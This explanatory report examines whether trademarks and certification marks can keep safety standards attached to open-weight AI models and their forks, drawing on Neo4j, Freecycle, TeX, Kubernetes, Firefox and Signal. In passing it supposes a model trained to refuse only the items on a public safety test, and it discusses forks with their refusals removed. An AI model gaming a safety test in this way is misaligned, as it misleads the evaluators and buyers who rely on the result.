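DeepSeek switched to the MIT License with R1, the successor to its V3 model. Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from a RAIL license to an open-source one and then back. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a large training dataset, under a license with use restrictions, then switched to an open data license, which allowed the institute to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0. McDuff and colleagues think developers are weighing responsible use against the uncertainty of clauses that nobody has standardized or taken to court.

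NVIDIA's adoption of OpenMDW for its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron models is part of the same trend, but it was a smaller change than it may seem because Chae and colleagues had already counted the company's earlier open-model license as permissive. In their January 2026 sample, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models still had use restrictions.

Other developers have kept their rules but left them out of the license. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source terms and, in accompanying guidance, asks users to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which are under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 does not allow such a policy, because it grants broad rights without limiting use and already sets out all the conditions for redistribution. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 most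 popular models, and none of their licenses or model cards mentions the policy.

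## What can the owner of a name legally stop?

Under American law, the owner of a name can object to how others use it, but usually has to show that their use is likely to mislead buyers about who made or approved a product. Removing a model's safeguards does not infringe a trademark. The federal trademark statute, the Lanham Act, also covers certification marks and false advertising, which matter to any developer who wants a name to stand for safety.

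### Confusion about who made or approved a product

An owner who sues for infringement must show a valid right in the mark and that the defendant's use is likely to confuse customers. Federal courts in the western states weigh eight factors, including how similar the marks are, how closely the products are related and how much care buyers take. Similar marks rarely cause confusion when the products are in distant fields. Producing OSS describes a mobile fish-pedicure business that adapted the foot-shaped logo of GNOME, a desktop software project. The head of the GNOME Foundation saw no infringement because nobody would connect the two.

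A developer can own a trademark in the name of a model it gives away. In Planetary Motion v. Techsplosion (2001), a federal appeals court held that distributing free software over the internet was enough to establish rights in its name.

Neo4j, a database company, fought the most useful case on forks. It had released versions of its database under open-source licenses. A consulting firm, PureThink, resold the commercial edition to government agencies until Neo4j ended the partnership in July 2017. Shortly before then, PureThink's founder, John Mark Suhy, set up a new company, iGov, which marketed a modified version of the open-source code as "Neo4j Enterprise" and "Government Package for Neo4j". Suhy later helped found a nonprofit that released a fork under a different name, ONgDB.

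The judge ruled for Neo4j without a trial. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2021), any reasonable consumer would have thought "Neo4j Enterprise" was the official product. iGov had also put the name in a web address and an email address that led customers to its own products. Some people who had trouble with ONgDB asked Neo4j for help. A model developer whose name stays on other people's derivatives can expect similar requests and may also be blamed for what they produce.

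The court gave the defendants three business days to remove the unlawful uses of the Neo4j name from their websites and GitHub pages, but it did not stop them from distributing ONgDB under its own name. Neo4j's trademark gave the company no power over the code, though its copyright claims were still pending.

### Truthful uses the owner has to accept

The defendants could also keep using the word "Neo4j" to explain what they had copied. The court said they could describe ONgDB as an "unaffiliated or independent" fork of Neo4j's source code, because that wording makes clear that the product isn't Neo4j's.

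Nominative use means using a mark to refer to its owner's product, and a defendant who relies on it must meet three conditions. The product must be hard to identify without the name, the defendant must use no more of the mark than necessary, and the defendant must do nothing that suggests sponsorship or endorsement. The judge decided that iGov had falsely suggested Neo4j's endorsement by repeating the name throughout its website, linking to Neo4j's manuals instead of writing its own, and using "Neo4j Enterprise" and "ONgDB" interchangeably. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the order in *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC* (2022). It reasoned that the defendants had put the mark in the names of their own products, so they were not using it to refer to Neo4j's.

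Even if a defendant fails this test, a court can order them to reword references to the owner's product but can't ban the references altogether, because the Constitution protects truthful speech about a product. Settlements can have a similar result. When Amazon forked the search software Elasticsearch as OpenSearch, its original developer, Elastic, sued over how Amazon presented the fork to customers. Amazon kept the fork, but Mitchell reports that under the settlement it used "Elasticsearch" less and its own brand more.

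An owner can't use the Lanham Act to silence critics either. The Freecycle Network, a nonprofit that helps people give away unwanted things, obtained an order forbidding a critic to disparage its trademark. The Ninth Circuit dissolved the order and held that trademark disparagement was not a valid claim under the act, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

### How lending a name can destroy the right to it

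In a separate case, Freecycle lost its trademarks because it had let local groups use them without supervising the groups. In October 2003, the organizer of a new group in Sunnyvale, California, asked for a logo. Freecycle's founder emailed back that she could take one from the website, as long as she didn't use it commercially. Two years later, Freecycle ordered the group to stop using the name and had Yahoo shut down its discussion page, but the group sued and won.

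Letting others use a mark without adequate quality control is called naked licensing, and courts treat it as abandoning the mark. In *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network*, Judge Callahan (2010) found that Freecycle had no contractual right to control the Sunnyvale group's quality, had not controlled it in practice, and could not reasonably rely on the group's own efforts. Freecycle had published rules of etiquette, but groups could adapt them freely. Its moderators had voted for a shared rule, "Keep it Free, Legal & Appropriate for All Ages", but Freecycle didn't require groups to adopt it, and the groups that did adopt it interpreted it in different ways. An owner can sometimes rely on a licensee it has worked with closely for years, but Freecycle had exchanged just one email with the Sunnyvale group about the logo.

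Google's *Trademarks in Open Source* suggests that many open-source collaborations could resemble Freecycle's loose network. The community around a model could resemble it too. A developer that invited everyone to put its name on fine-tuned versions, and asked only that they follow a voluntary safety guide, would have little evidence to offer a court if it later tried to stop someone from using the name.

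Owners sometimes take this rule too far and threaten everyone who mentions the name. Mitchell calls that absolutism lazy or a cover for aggression. Someone who truthfully describes a derivative as based on a model doesn't need a license, so a developer who tolerates the description hasn't granted one. But an owner who keeps ignoring misuse can lose the mark. Under the Lanham Act's definitions in the U.S. Code (2023), a mark also counts as abandoned if the owner's conduct, including a failure to act, causes it to lose its significance as a mark.

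The control the law requires may also have little to do with safety. Callahan noted that an owner needs only enough control to meet customers' reasonable expectations. If customers associate a model's name with speed and low cost, the name's owner could probably keep the trademark while letting licensees weaken the model's refusals.

### Names that are too descriptive to own

A developer might prefer to own a plain phrase such as "safe model" because buyers would understand it at once. The phrase would be hard to protect, though, because trademark law discourages companies from claiming ordinary descriptions that their competitors need. Mitchell points out that a description can gain protection if buyers come to associate it with one company, as with the hotel name Comfort Inn & Suites. Buyers are unlikely to associate a phrase with one company if every AI company uses it in its marketing.

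The Open Source Initiative hoped to make "open source" a certification mark, but gave up in 1999 after concluding that the trademark office would find the term too descriptive. It turned to the label "OSI Certified" instead. The Initiative still publishes the best-known definition of open source, but if a company calls a model "open source" while restricting its use, the Initiative can complain in public but has no trademark in the phrase to enforce.

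A distinctive name can also become generic, meaning the public comes to understand it as the name of a kind of product. *Certification Mark Pitfalls* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) discusses Gruyère as an example. Swiss and French producers wanted to reserve the word for cheese from their region, but in 2023 an American appeals court decided that buyers understood it as a type of cheese that could come from anywhere. A safety mark could fail in the same way if engineers began using its name for any model that refuses harmful requests.

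### Why a developer can't certify its own models

An ordinary trademark suits a developer's own releases. A shared mark for many companies' models needs to be a certification mark, which under the U.S. Code can be used to certify features such as origin, quality or accuracy. Under *15 U.S.C. 1054 (Section 4 of the Lanham Act)*, people, states and cities can register one even if they have no business of their own, as long as they exercise "legitimate control" over its use.

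*Missing the (Certification) Mark* (Rubin, 2019) explains that each registration contains a certification statement, which defines what the mark certifies. Applicants file their standards with the trademark office, where anyone can read them. A buyer can therefore find out what a registered safety mark is supposed to mean, which is often impossible with a badge that a developer made up.

The section of the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* that deals with certification marks lists four reasons for cancelling one. Anyone who believes the registration harms them can raise these at any time:

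- The owner does not control how people use the mark, or cannot legitimately do so.
- The owner makes or markets goods or services that carry the mark.
- The owner lets people use the mark for some purpose other than certifying.
- The owner "discriminately refuses" to certify someone who meets the standard.

The rule against making or marketing certified goods prevents a developer from owning a certification mark that appears on its own models. OpenAI, for example, could not register a safety seal and award it to gpt-oss without putting the registration at risk. Read literally, the statute might allow a company to own a seal that appeared only on other people's models, including derivatives of its own. The company would then have to certify any competitor's model that passed, and its original model could never carry the seal. The European Union is stricter. It bars anyone whose business supplies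 the kind of goods or services being certified from owning the mark, so no AI developer could own one for AI models.

A developer's two practical alternatives are to support a mark that an independent body owns or to license its own ordinary trademark to people whose versions pass a conformance test. The keepers of the typesetting program TeX and the server-management system Kubernetes have similarly tied those names to tests. With an ordinary trademark, the developer can in effect certify itself and can turn people away for almost any reason, but buyers have only its word that it applied the test fairly.

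The rule against discriminatory refusal could also cause trouble for an independent certifier. Suppose a company with a record of hiding test results submits a model that passes. A certifier that refused it out of distrust would risk losing the registration, unless the published standard covered the company's conduct as well as the model's behavior. Owners do sometimes refuse qualifying goods. Rubin describes how Alaska's agriculture agency, which owns the "Alaska Grown" mark, declined to certify cannabis grown in the state because it feared losing federal funds. Such an owner faces no consequences until somebody petitions to cancel the registration. The FTC's *Lanham Trade Mark Act* page confirms that the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, may also apply for cancellation, and the statute exempts it from the fee.

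The duty of control would take the most work for anyone certifying open-weight models. People who make derivative models often copy text from the parent's model card. If that text includes a safety badge, the badge will appear on models nobody has tested, even though no one meant to deceive. The certifier would have to find these copies and get the badge removed, or a challenger could argue that the certifier had lost control of the mark.

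### Suing over a false safety claim

Most safety claims on download pages involve no registered mark. They are factual claims, such as "safety-tested" or "keeps all the original safeguards". The Lanham Act lets a business sue over false advertising if the advertiser misstated a fact, the statement tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, and the deception was likely to influence purchases. The statement must also enter interstate commerce and injure, or be likely to injure, the business suing.

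Neo4j proved injury partly by pointing to a customer that chose ONgDB instead, which cost Neo4j more than $2.2 million in revenue. A developer that gives its model away may have no lost sales, but damage to its business reputation also qualifies as injury. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in sales or reputation, which excludes even a business tricked into buying an inferior product. The developer whose name was attached to a false safety claim could therefore sue, but the hospital administrator who trusted the claim would need some other law, such as a state consumer-protection statute.

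The Neo4j ruling most relevant to derivatives concerned the phrase "drop-in replacement". iGov told customers that each version of ONgDB could replace the same version of Neo4j's commercial edition. After Neo4j stopped publishing that edition's code, a founder of the nonprofit behind ONgDB admitted that the nonprofit could no longer reliably guarantee this and was unwilling to do the necessary testing, but iGov kept making the claim. The court held that claims about those later versions could not be verified and were therefore false or misleading. Someone who fine-tunes a model and advertises, without testing, that its refusals are "the same as the original's" is taking a similar risk.

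A more famous part of the case is a weaker precedent than people have suggested. Neo4j had released one version of its software under the AGPL, a copyleft license, with an added restriction on resale called the Commons Clause. The makers of ONgDB deleted the restriction and advertised the result as "free and open source". Both courts held that this claim was false. The Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* presented the outcome as a victory for the accepted meaning of "open source".

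*The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink* (Mitchell, 2022) shows that the courts decided something much narrower. The two sides had agreed that the truth of the claim depended on whether the license allowed anyone to delete the Commons Clause, and the trial court decided that the license did not. The court even described the software with the Commons Clause attached as under "an open source license", which the Initiative would deny. Neither court mentioned the Initiative or its definition, and the appeals court marked its decision as non-precedential.

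Kühn (2022), in *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, adds that the appeal concerned only a temporary order, which bound no one except the defendants. Kühn helped write the AGPL and thinks the trial court misread its clause on added restrictions, because the drafters wanted users to be able to remove them. The dispute over that clause continued in a later appeal, in which the Software Freedom Conservancy sided with users (*SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7*, 2025).

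"Safe" would be even harder to litigate than "open source", because it has no definition as widely accepted as the Initiative's. A court might dismiss the word as sales talk. A claim that a model refused 95% of the requests on a named test is much easier to disprove, and a claim that a particular body certified the model is the easiest.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against false certification claims even when no competitor sues. Its statute forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the agency doesn't need to own a trademark or show lost sales. In its environmental marketing guides, the commission treats false claims of independent third-party certification as deceptive. It could apply the same principle to a company that invents a safety certification for its model. It is much less likely to pursue a hobbyist who posts a free model with a badge left over from the parent model's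 page.

### Uses of the name abroad

Trademark rights are national. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy equipment, won about $96 million from former foreign distributors that had sold copies under its brand, mostly outside the United States. In Abitron v. Hetronic (2023), the Supreme Court threw out that judgment and held that the Lanham Act's infringement provisions apply only when the defendant uses the mark in domestic commerce.

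When a model is on the internet, it isn't always clear where its name is being used. A programmer in Berlin might upload a misleadingly named derivative to Hugging Face, where American companies find and download it. Justice Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a mark is used wherever it identifies the source of goods in commerce, and on that view an American owner would have a good claim. If the same programmer offered the file only to German customers on a German site, the owner would probably have no claim under the Lanham Act and would need rights in the name under German or European law. Likewise, Z.ai would need American rights in the name GLM to stop its misuse in the United States.

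### Four forks of one model

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model called Larkspur, a registered trademark, under the MIT License. Buyers know Larkspur for reliably refusing to help with weapons or hacking. Four people then publish their own versions.

The maker of one version renames it Bramble and doesn't mention Larkspur in the advertising. Larkspur's owner can't stop Bramble, even if its maker has removed every safeguard. The old name may remain in the files, because other software sometimes looks for it when loading a model. Mitchell describes names embedded in code as a recurring problem for forks and thinks the law on them is unsettled. Still, the owner would struggle to show that a line in a configuration file had confused a buyer about who made Bramble.

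Suppose another person uploads an exact copy of Larkspur and keeps the name. The name is accurate because the file is the owner's product, and anyone who downloads it gets the refusals they expect. The owner can't object simply because the copy came from someone else, but it can object if the uploader poses as an official distributor or uses the logo to imply approval. A compressed copy is harder to judge. American courts generally don't treat goods as genuine if they differ materially from what the owner sells, so the answer could depend on whether compression noticeably changed what the model refuses.

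The owner's best case is against someone who trains the refusals away and still calls the result Larkspur. Buyers would think they were getting the developer's model, with the behavior that made it popular. The owner could sue for infringement, and also for false advertising if the download page repeated the original's safety results. It could also ask the host to take the page down and ask a court to forbid further use of the name. A win would protect the hospital administrator from downloading this version by mistake. But it would not remove copies people already had, and the maker could immediately upload the same weights under the name Bramble.

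The remaining version is called "Larkspur with safeguards removed". The description is true, and it would be hard to explain the product without naming Larkspur. But the mark is part of the product's name, which is what the Ninth Circuit objected to in the Neo4j case. A buyer might mistake the version for a special edition from the same developer, as agencies could have done with the "Government Package for Neo4j". The owner therefore has a plausible complaint about the title, but almost none about a descriptive sentence underneath it.

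If Larkspur were famous among the general public, its owner could also argue that the title tarnished the name's reputation, even if it confused no one. That claim doesn't apply to noncommercial uses, and few open-weight models are so well known. If the original had earned an independent certifier's safety seal, the certifier would be in a stronger position. It could insist that the seal be removed from this version, however candid the title, because displaying the seal would be a false claim.

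If Larkspur's developer sues over the name and wins, the maker of the fork can still release the same file as "Bramble, an unaffiliated fork of Larkspur without its safeguards". Anyone searching for a version of Larkspur without its refusals will find it just as easily as before.

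## When has a protected name kept a standard alive in free software?

Trademark law gives the owner of a model's name little power over a renamed fork. Free-software projects have worked under the same limit for more than forty years, some of them successfully. A protected name has kept independent versions of TeX and Kubernetes compatible, even though people could rework the code. Mozilla kept the Firefox name tied to its own idea of quality, but this led to a ten-year quarrel with a distributor whose changes it eventually accepted. Control of the Signal name did not stop another company from selling a modified version of the messaging app that lacked the original's privacy, and senior American officials used that version.

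### TeX and the trip test

TeX is a typesetting program that the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in 1982. An author types text mixed with commands, and TeX works out where every character goes on the page. Knuth released the source code so that people could adapt it to their own computers, but he wanted a document to come out the same on every computer.

Knuth reserved the name TeX for programs that meet two conditions, which he proposed in *A torture test for TEX* (1990). The program's author "must be happy with the way it works" on the local system, and the program "must produce the correct results from TRIP.TEX". He didn't want "faulty imitations" to pass as TeX, and he promised to do whatever he could to suppress them. The American Mathematical Society owns the trademark.

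TRIP.TEX is a file of typesetting commands that authors would not normally write. Knuth had found that ordinary use exercises only about half the instructions in a large program of this kind, so a faulty version can seem fine for months until someone uses the other half. In TRIP.TEX he did everything in an unexpected way. He set normally positive quantities to zero or below, made deliberate errors, and kept adding complications until more than 99% of TeX's code had run at least once.

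Anyone who adapts TeX to a new machine runs Knuth's test file and compares the results with master copies in the manual. The two must match except for a few listed differences, such as dates, small rounding errors and help messages in another language. Knuth spent many hours checking the master copies by hand, so others need only make the comparison. The TeX FAQ's *How can I be sure it's really TeX?* notes that the test doesn't cover any real-world problem, and that distributors would also try a new version on real documents.

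In July 2002, subscribers to a Debian mailing list argued about whether passing the test was enough for a program to be called TeX. Thomas Bushnell read the manual literally and concluded that any program meeting both conditions could use the name. Frank Mittelbach, a developer of the related system LaTeX, replied in *Re: User's thoughts about LPPL* that he could then write a program that ignored its input and printed the results the test expected, and call it TeX as long as he was happy with it. He believed Knuth had made his real meaning clear on other occasions, but conceded that it might not be written into any license.

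Mittelbach's fake would satisfy the manual, but it would fail the first time someone tried to typeset a letter. TeX can rely on a fixed, public test partly because its users also test the program by using it every day. A model trained to refuse exactly the requests on a public safety test would be harder to detect, because most of its users would never make the other harmful requests and see how it responded.

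### LaTeX's renaming rule

LaTeX is a large collection of files that runs on top of TeX and handles tasks such as document layout. In 1993 its developers released a new version with a rule, modeled on Knuth's, that anyone who changes a file must first rename it. Mittelbach (2011), in *Reflections on the history of the LATEX Project Public License (LPPL)*, explains that a LaTeX document loads other files by name, and its author relies on each of them to do the same thing everywhere. If somebody changes a file but keeps its name, a document may print differently on another person's computer without any warning. If the changed file has a new name, old documents still load the original.

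Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement, called the renaming rule annoying and only just acceptable. He accepted it because TeX lets a user substitute another file for the one named in a document. Some people at Debian objected more strongly, arguing that a duty to rename was a restriction and so had no place in free software. Boris Veytsman, who defended the rule, wrote that he was for freedom of speech but against "the freedom of my grocer to call a 950g weight 'a kilogram'". The argument ran to about 1,600 messages between July 2002 and June 2003.

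The LaTeX developers eventually softened the rule. A modified file may keep its name if it clearly identifies itself as modified when it runs. Whoever distributes it must also describe the changes in detail and either supply the original or explain where to get it. These duties would be useful for models because they go further than those in MIT or Apache 2.0. Most people who modify LaTeX files still rename them, and Mittelbach reports that nearly all TeX and LaTeX documents from the previous two decades could still be typeset.

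The renaming rule also meant that when a file's author died or lost interest, a successor couldn't fix its bugs without giving up the name that everyone's documents used. The revised license lets a new maintainer take over abandoned work and keep the name. A similar problem could arise if a model's developer closes down and somebody else is willing to maintain its safeguards but has no right to its name.

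TeX and LaTeX had more legal support than a model released under MIT would have. LaTeX's rule was a condition of its copyright license. Knuth described TeX as in the public domain, but he also claimed copyright to try to forbid copies of incorrect versions. Kubernetes is a better guide to what a name can do without legal support from the license.

### How a product becomes Certified Kubernetes

Kubernetes manages applications that run across many computers. Its license is Apache 2.0, so anyone may change it, and many cloud companies sell their own versions. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, oversees the project. According to CNCF's *Conformance Programs*, a project that wants to discourage incompatible versions can keep its license unchanged and set up a conformance program that lets people whose versions pass a test use the project's badge and sometimes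 its name.

A vendor that wants to call its product Certified Kubernetes goes through these steps:

1. It runs the public test suite with a free tool. This can take an hour or more, and the vendor may not skip any of the required tests.
2. It signs a participation form and posts the results on GitHub, with an explanation of how to reproduce them.
3. Software checks that all the required tests are there and that the product passed them. A human reviewer then accepts the submission or asks questions.
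4. The vendor may now display the logo and combine the Kubernetes name with its own, as in "XYZ Kubernetes".
5. It certifies a newer version about once a year, or its right to use the name runs out.

The vendor runs its own tests, so it could post false results. The main protection against this is that customers can run the same tests, and CNCF's terms forbid vendors to stop them. If a customer's results show that a product fails, or the vendor has changed it so that it no longer conforms, the Linux Foundation can send a notice giving the vendor 30 days to pass again. A vendor that doesn't pass must stop using the name in new material and remove it from existing websites and marketing within another 30 days. The foundation can also ask to inspect products, but it doesn't have to find every fault itself.

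In October 2017, when its certification program was in beta, the Kubernetes project knew of more than 60 versions of its software. The next month, the Linux Foundation's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program with 32 Conformant Distributions* (2017) listed products from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Alibaba and many smaller companies. By November 2025 there were more than 100 certified products, according to CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025). Vendors were still joining in May 2026, when Nallapeta announced in *k0rdent Child Clusters Pass CNCF Kubernetes v1.35 Conformance Testing* (2026) that another product had passed. These totals exclude products whose makers never applied, so they don't show how many incompatible versions are in use.

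Vendors want the mark because their customers worry about being stuck with one supplier, and the mark is evidence that applications built on one version of Kubernetes will run elsewhere. Firms that sell software for Kubernetes benefit too, since they can expect their products to work on any certified version. In the launch announcement, Google described certification as a way for vendors to prove that they were offering "pure Kubernetes", and a founder of Mesosphere welcomed a safeguard against forks that "degrade the user experience". Companies tend to be positive in press releases, but they also kept renewing their certification, which took some work.

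The mark doesn't imply much beyond compatibility. Under CNCF's terms, vendors may not say that CNCF has certified their products, because taking part isn't an endorsement. Buyers might understandably miss this, since the launch announcement included the phrase "CNCF certifies their submission".

People could misread CNCF's newer mark for AI platforms more seriously. CNCF (2026) reported that the number of certified platforms grew from 18 to 31 between November 2025 and March 2026. At that point vendors were still assessing themselves, and CNCF was planning automated tests. The requirements mostly concern whether AI software runs reliably on different companies' systems, although they also cover keeping AI agents inside assigned limits. At the launch, an executive from the cloud company Akamai connected the program with "responsible AI". But a certified platform could run a model with its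 refusals removed as reliably as the original, so a hospital administrator would be mistaken to take the mark as a promise about the model's behavior.

### Why Debian's Firefox became Iceweasel

Mozilla had no test that would settle whether a modified browser deserved the Firefox name. It relied on its staff to approve changes.

Debian, a free operating system, had been making its own changes to Firefox. Mike Hommey, who helped maintain Debian's version of the browser, listed them in October 2006 in *Facts about Debian and Mozilla® Firefox®*, which he wrote as glandium. Debian had turned off Firefox's updater because its users got their updates from Debian. It had fixed the browser to work on types of processors that Mozilla didn't seem to care about, and it used software libraries already in the operating system instead of Mozilla's copies. People on Mozilla's side had complained of patches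 100,000 lines long. Hommey counted 2,654 lines, leaving out Debian's packaging files and some automatically generated code.

*The end of the Iceweasel Age* (Willis, 2016) traces the dispute between Debian and Mozilla over Firefox's name and logo to 2004. Mozilla's policy at the time barred distributors that used the logo from changing the browser's search engines, extensions or folders, and required approval for other modifications. Debian used the name without the logo for a while. According to InternetNews's *Firefox Not Really Free?*, Mozilla's Mike Connor told Debian in 2006 to submit its patches for approval and to use the name and logo together or not at all.

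Debian felt unable to agree to Mozilla's terms. Its rules for free software didn't allow the logo files, because their copyright license prohibited modification. Mozilla could have given Debian special permission, but the rules also barred Debian from relying on rights it couldn't pass on to its users, some of whom build their own operating systems from Debian's. Debian therefore renamed its version of Firefox to Iceweasel in November 2006 and kept shipping nearly the same browser.

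Because of Mozilla's naming rule, someone who installed a program called Firefox could reasonably expect that Mozilla had made it or at least accepted the changes. Mozilla argued in its trademark policy that people who choose software have only trust to go on, and that they soon lose it if an organization lets others put its name on inferior goods. Mozilla often received reports of websites that sold its free browser or used the Firefox name to promote other products.

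But the rule also applied to changes that helped users. Debian supported each stable release for about two years, much longer than Mozilla supported a version of Firefox, so it added recent security fixes to older versions. Willis reports that Mozilla objected to this early in the dispute. In an October 2006 post to an Ubuntu mailing list, *blog entry: "The Name 'Firefox' Not Allowed In Ubuntu?"*, a contributor predicted that the few people approving changes would become a bottleneck and might even delay security upgrades. The writer suggested that Mozilla instead offer distributors a reasonable test procedure, which is roughly what CNCF did for Kubernetes eleven years later.

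Approval by people can also look unfair, whether or not it is. Hommey complained that Ubuntu used all of Debian's patches plus others, yet stayed on good terms with Mozilla. He was not neutral, but without a published test, neither he nor Mozilla could easily show whether his version was as good as Ubuntu's.

The dispute ended in 2016. By then Mozilla had put the logo under the same terms as the name and had started maintaining some versions of Firefox for longer. Debian agreed to use those versions and to move to the next one when Mozilla's support ran out. Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru wrote that the company trusted Debian's maintainers to use their best judgment. Connor (2016), who had filed the original complaint, didn't regard this as an exception, and said in *Bug#815006* that Mozilla had always tried to permit changes that didn't harm users' security or privacy, or upset their expectations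 of how Firefox behaves. Systems based on Debian could use the name on the same terms if their patches were similar. Hommey, writing as glandium (2016) in *RIP Iceweasel, 13 Nov 2006*, announced that he had uploaded Firefox to Debian's development version on March 10.

Mozilla's distribution policy still requires written permission from anyone who changes even the default home page and wants to keep calling the browser Firefox. Debian regained the use of the Firefox name because Mozilla had watched Debian's work for a decade and come to trust the people doing it. An AI developer could handle a few established partners this way, but it couldn't get to know everyone who makes a derivative of a popular model.

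### Signal and TeleMessage

Signal is a free messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only the phones of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages. Its code is public, and others may modify it. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold a modified version called TM SGNL that saved a copy of every message. Its customers included government agencies and financial firms. Few other people had heard of it until April 30, 2025, when Reuters photographed Mike Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser, checking the app during a cabinet meeting.

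In a promotional video that it later deleted, TeleMessage said its app kept Signal's security "intact" and that archiving was the "only difference", according to the 404 Media report *Signal Clone TeleMessage Deleted Video About How It Works*. Its documentation described end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive. But Lee (2025) analyzed the app's source code and found that TeleMessage could read its customers' chats (*Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials*). Tenable's *CVE-2025-47729*, the public record of the flaw, likewise states that TeleMessage's archive server held unencrypted messages.

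404 Media's *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* reported that a hacker broke into TeleMessage in May 2025 and stole the contents of some direct messages and group chats. Reuters' *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole data* (2025) identified more than 60 government users in the leaked material, including disaster responders, customs officials, diplomats, Secret Service members and at least one person at the White House. The messages Reuters reviewed covered about a day, and many were fragments. Lee later identified hundreds of TeleMessage customers in a larger set of leaked data, including JP Morgan and the Washington, DC police.

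Signal's control of its name couldn't have prevented this. The agencies bought a modified version, TM SGNL, because they wanted an archive, which Signal doesn't provide. They didn't mistake it for the ordinary app. Even if Signal had forced TeleMessage to stop mentioning it, TeleMessage could still have sold the same app with the same server. Signal might have had a better complaint about the claim that its security was intact, since that was a false statement about what buyers were getting. But someone first had to discover that it was false, and the hacker had already taken the messages by the time Lee published his analysis.

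The breach also affected people who had chosen the genuine Signal app, because TM SGNL could exchange messages with it. If a journalist using Signal wrote to an official using TM SGNL, a readable copy could end up on TeleMessage's server. The journalist's app was accurately named and worked properly, but that couldn't protect a message once it reached the official's phone. A safeguard in an open-weight model has the same weakness when the person at risk isn't the one who picks the model.

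### Four conditions for success

These four cases suggest that a protected name needs several things to keep a standard alive: a test that is easy to repeat, a property that buyers themselves need, a mark worth having, and an owner who polices the mark. Four cases can't prove a general rule, especially when all of them involve well-known projects.

| Case | Cheap, repeatable test | Property buyers need | Mark worth having | Owner who polices it |
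|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeX | Yes, the trip test | Yes, identical pages everywhere | Yes, users look for real TeX | Knuth promised to |
| Certified Kubernetes | Yes, an automated suite | Yes, freedom to change suppliers | Yes, it helps vendors sell | Yes, with customers' help |
| Firefox in Debian | No, staff approved changes | Partly, a browser they could trust | Not at the price Mozilla asked | Yes, strictly |
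| Signal and TeleMessage | None for modified versions | No, agencies needed an archive | No, TM SGNL sold without it | Would not have helped |

Comparing Kubernetes with Firefox shows most clearly why a test matters. The owners of both names wanted other people's versions to behave as users expected. A Kubernetes vendor can find out in an afternoon whether its product qualifies, and if it disagrees with the result, it can dispute the specific test that failed. Debian had to persuade people at Mozilla that its changes were harmless, and the two sides spent years arguing about each other's motives.

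A test is little use if buyers don't care about the result. TeX's users would abandon a version that changed their line breaks, so anyone offering a version has a reason to get it right even without Knuth's threats. TeleMessage's customers presumably wanted privacy, but they cared more about keeping records. They could tell at once whether the archive was working but had to trust the company about the encryption.

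A protected name can keep a standard alive only if the name is valuable enough to justify the work of earning it. Kubernetes vendors compete for customers who know Kubernetes but may not know the vendors. Debian's users got their browser with the operating system whatever it was called, so Debian could give up a famous name more easily than its principles about modification. A company selling a fine-tuned model to hospitals may be more like the Kubernetes vendor, while a hobbyist giving one away has even less reason than Debian to accept conditions for using a name.

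Owners have to police a protected name because buyers soon learn nothing from a name that anyone can misuse, and the owner may lose the legal right to it, as Freecycle found. But strict enforcement isn't enough by itself. Mozilla enforced its rule firmly, and for ten years the only result was that a good version of its browser used another name. CNCF can be less watchful because customers have both the means and the motive to report a product that fails.

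### Why safety is harder to protect than compatibility

Compatibility meets these conditions almost naturally. A programmer who uses a model to sort invoices, and doesn't care whether it refuses dangerous requests, still needs his software to run. If an update breaks it, he will know the same day and complain to the vendor, but an update that removes the model's refusals won't change how his invoices are sorted.

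The harm also falls on different people. A buyer harmed by an incompatible product can switch to another. When a model helps someone write attack code, the victims can't punish the model's maker by taking their business elsewhere. The attacker got what he wanted and has no reason to report a fault.

Compatibility is also easier to test than safety. Knuth could print the correct output and ask everyone to match it. No reference output covers everything a safe model should say, and two models can refuse the same request in different words. Knuth also had to think of every awkward input only once, since nobody gains much by making a typesetting program fail after it has passed. People do try to get past a model's refusals, and they can use any request the test left out.

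Finally, breaking a compatibility standard rarely wins customers, whereas some makers of modified models attract users by removing the safeguards. A mark can deter these makers only if they would lose more by giving it up than they would gain from the change. With Android phones and electrical goods, much of that loss comes from the power of other companies or regulators to shut a product out, which a name alone doesn't provide.

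Some safety properties are closer to compatibility than others. A hospital has its own reasons to want a model that won't reveal one patient's records to another, and it could test a fine-tuned version with invented patients before buying it. A developer might well build a respected mark around a property like that, much as CNCF did with portability. It would be harder to build one around refusing to help with weapons, because the hospital's staff are unlikely to ask for that help.

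## What do AI developers' naming rules achieve?

AI developers have used naming rules mainly to get credit for their models. A company can train a model to never refuse a request and still comply fully with the best-known rules. One of these rules requires the company to put the original developer's trademark on the modified model.

### Two opposite rules from Meta

Meta's *Trademark Policy* for its open-source software projects prohibits using a project's name, or anything similar, in the name or logo of a fork or of software built on top of the project. The ban also covers domain names, usernames and mobile apps. People may still use a project's name to refer to the project itself (nominative use), but they may not use its logo this way. Meta explains that trademarks let users know they can rely on the quality a brand represents.

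Meta's Llama licenses take the opposite approach. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who builds a model from Llama and distributes it must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. They must also display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a website or in the product's documentation, and pass on a copy of the license. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same naming rule.

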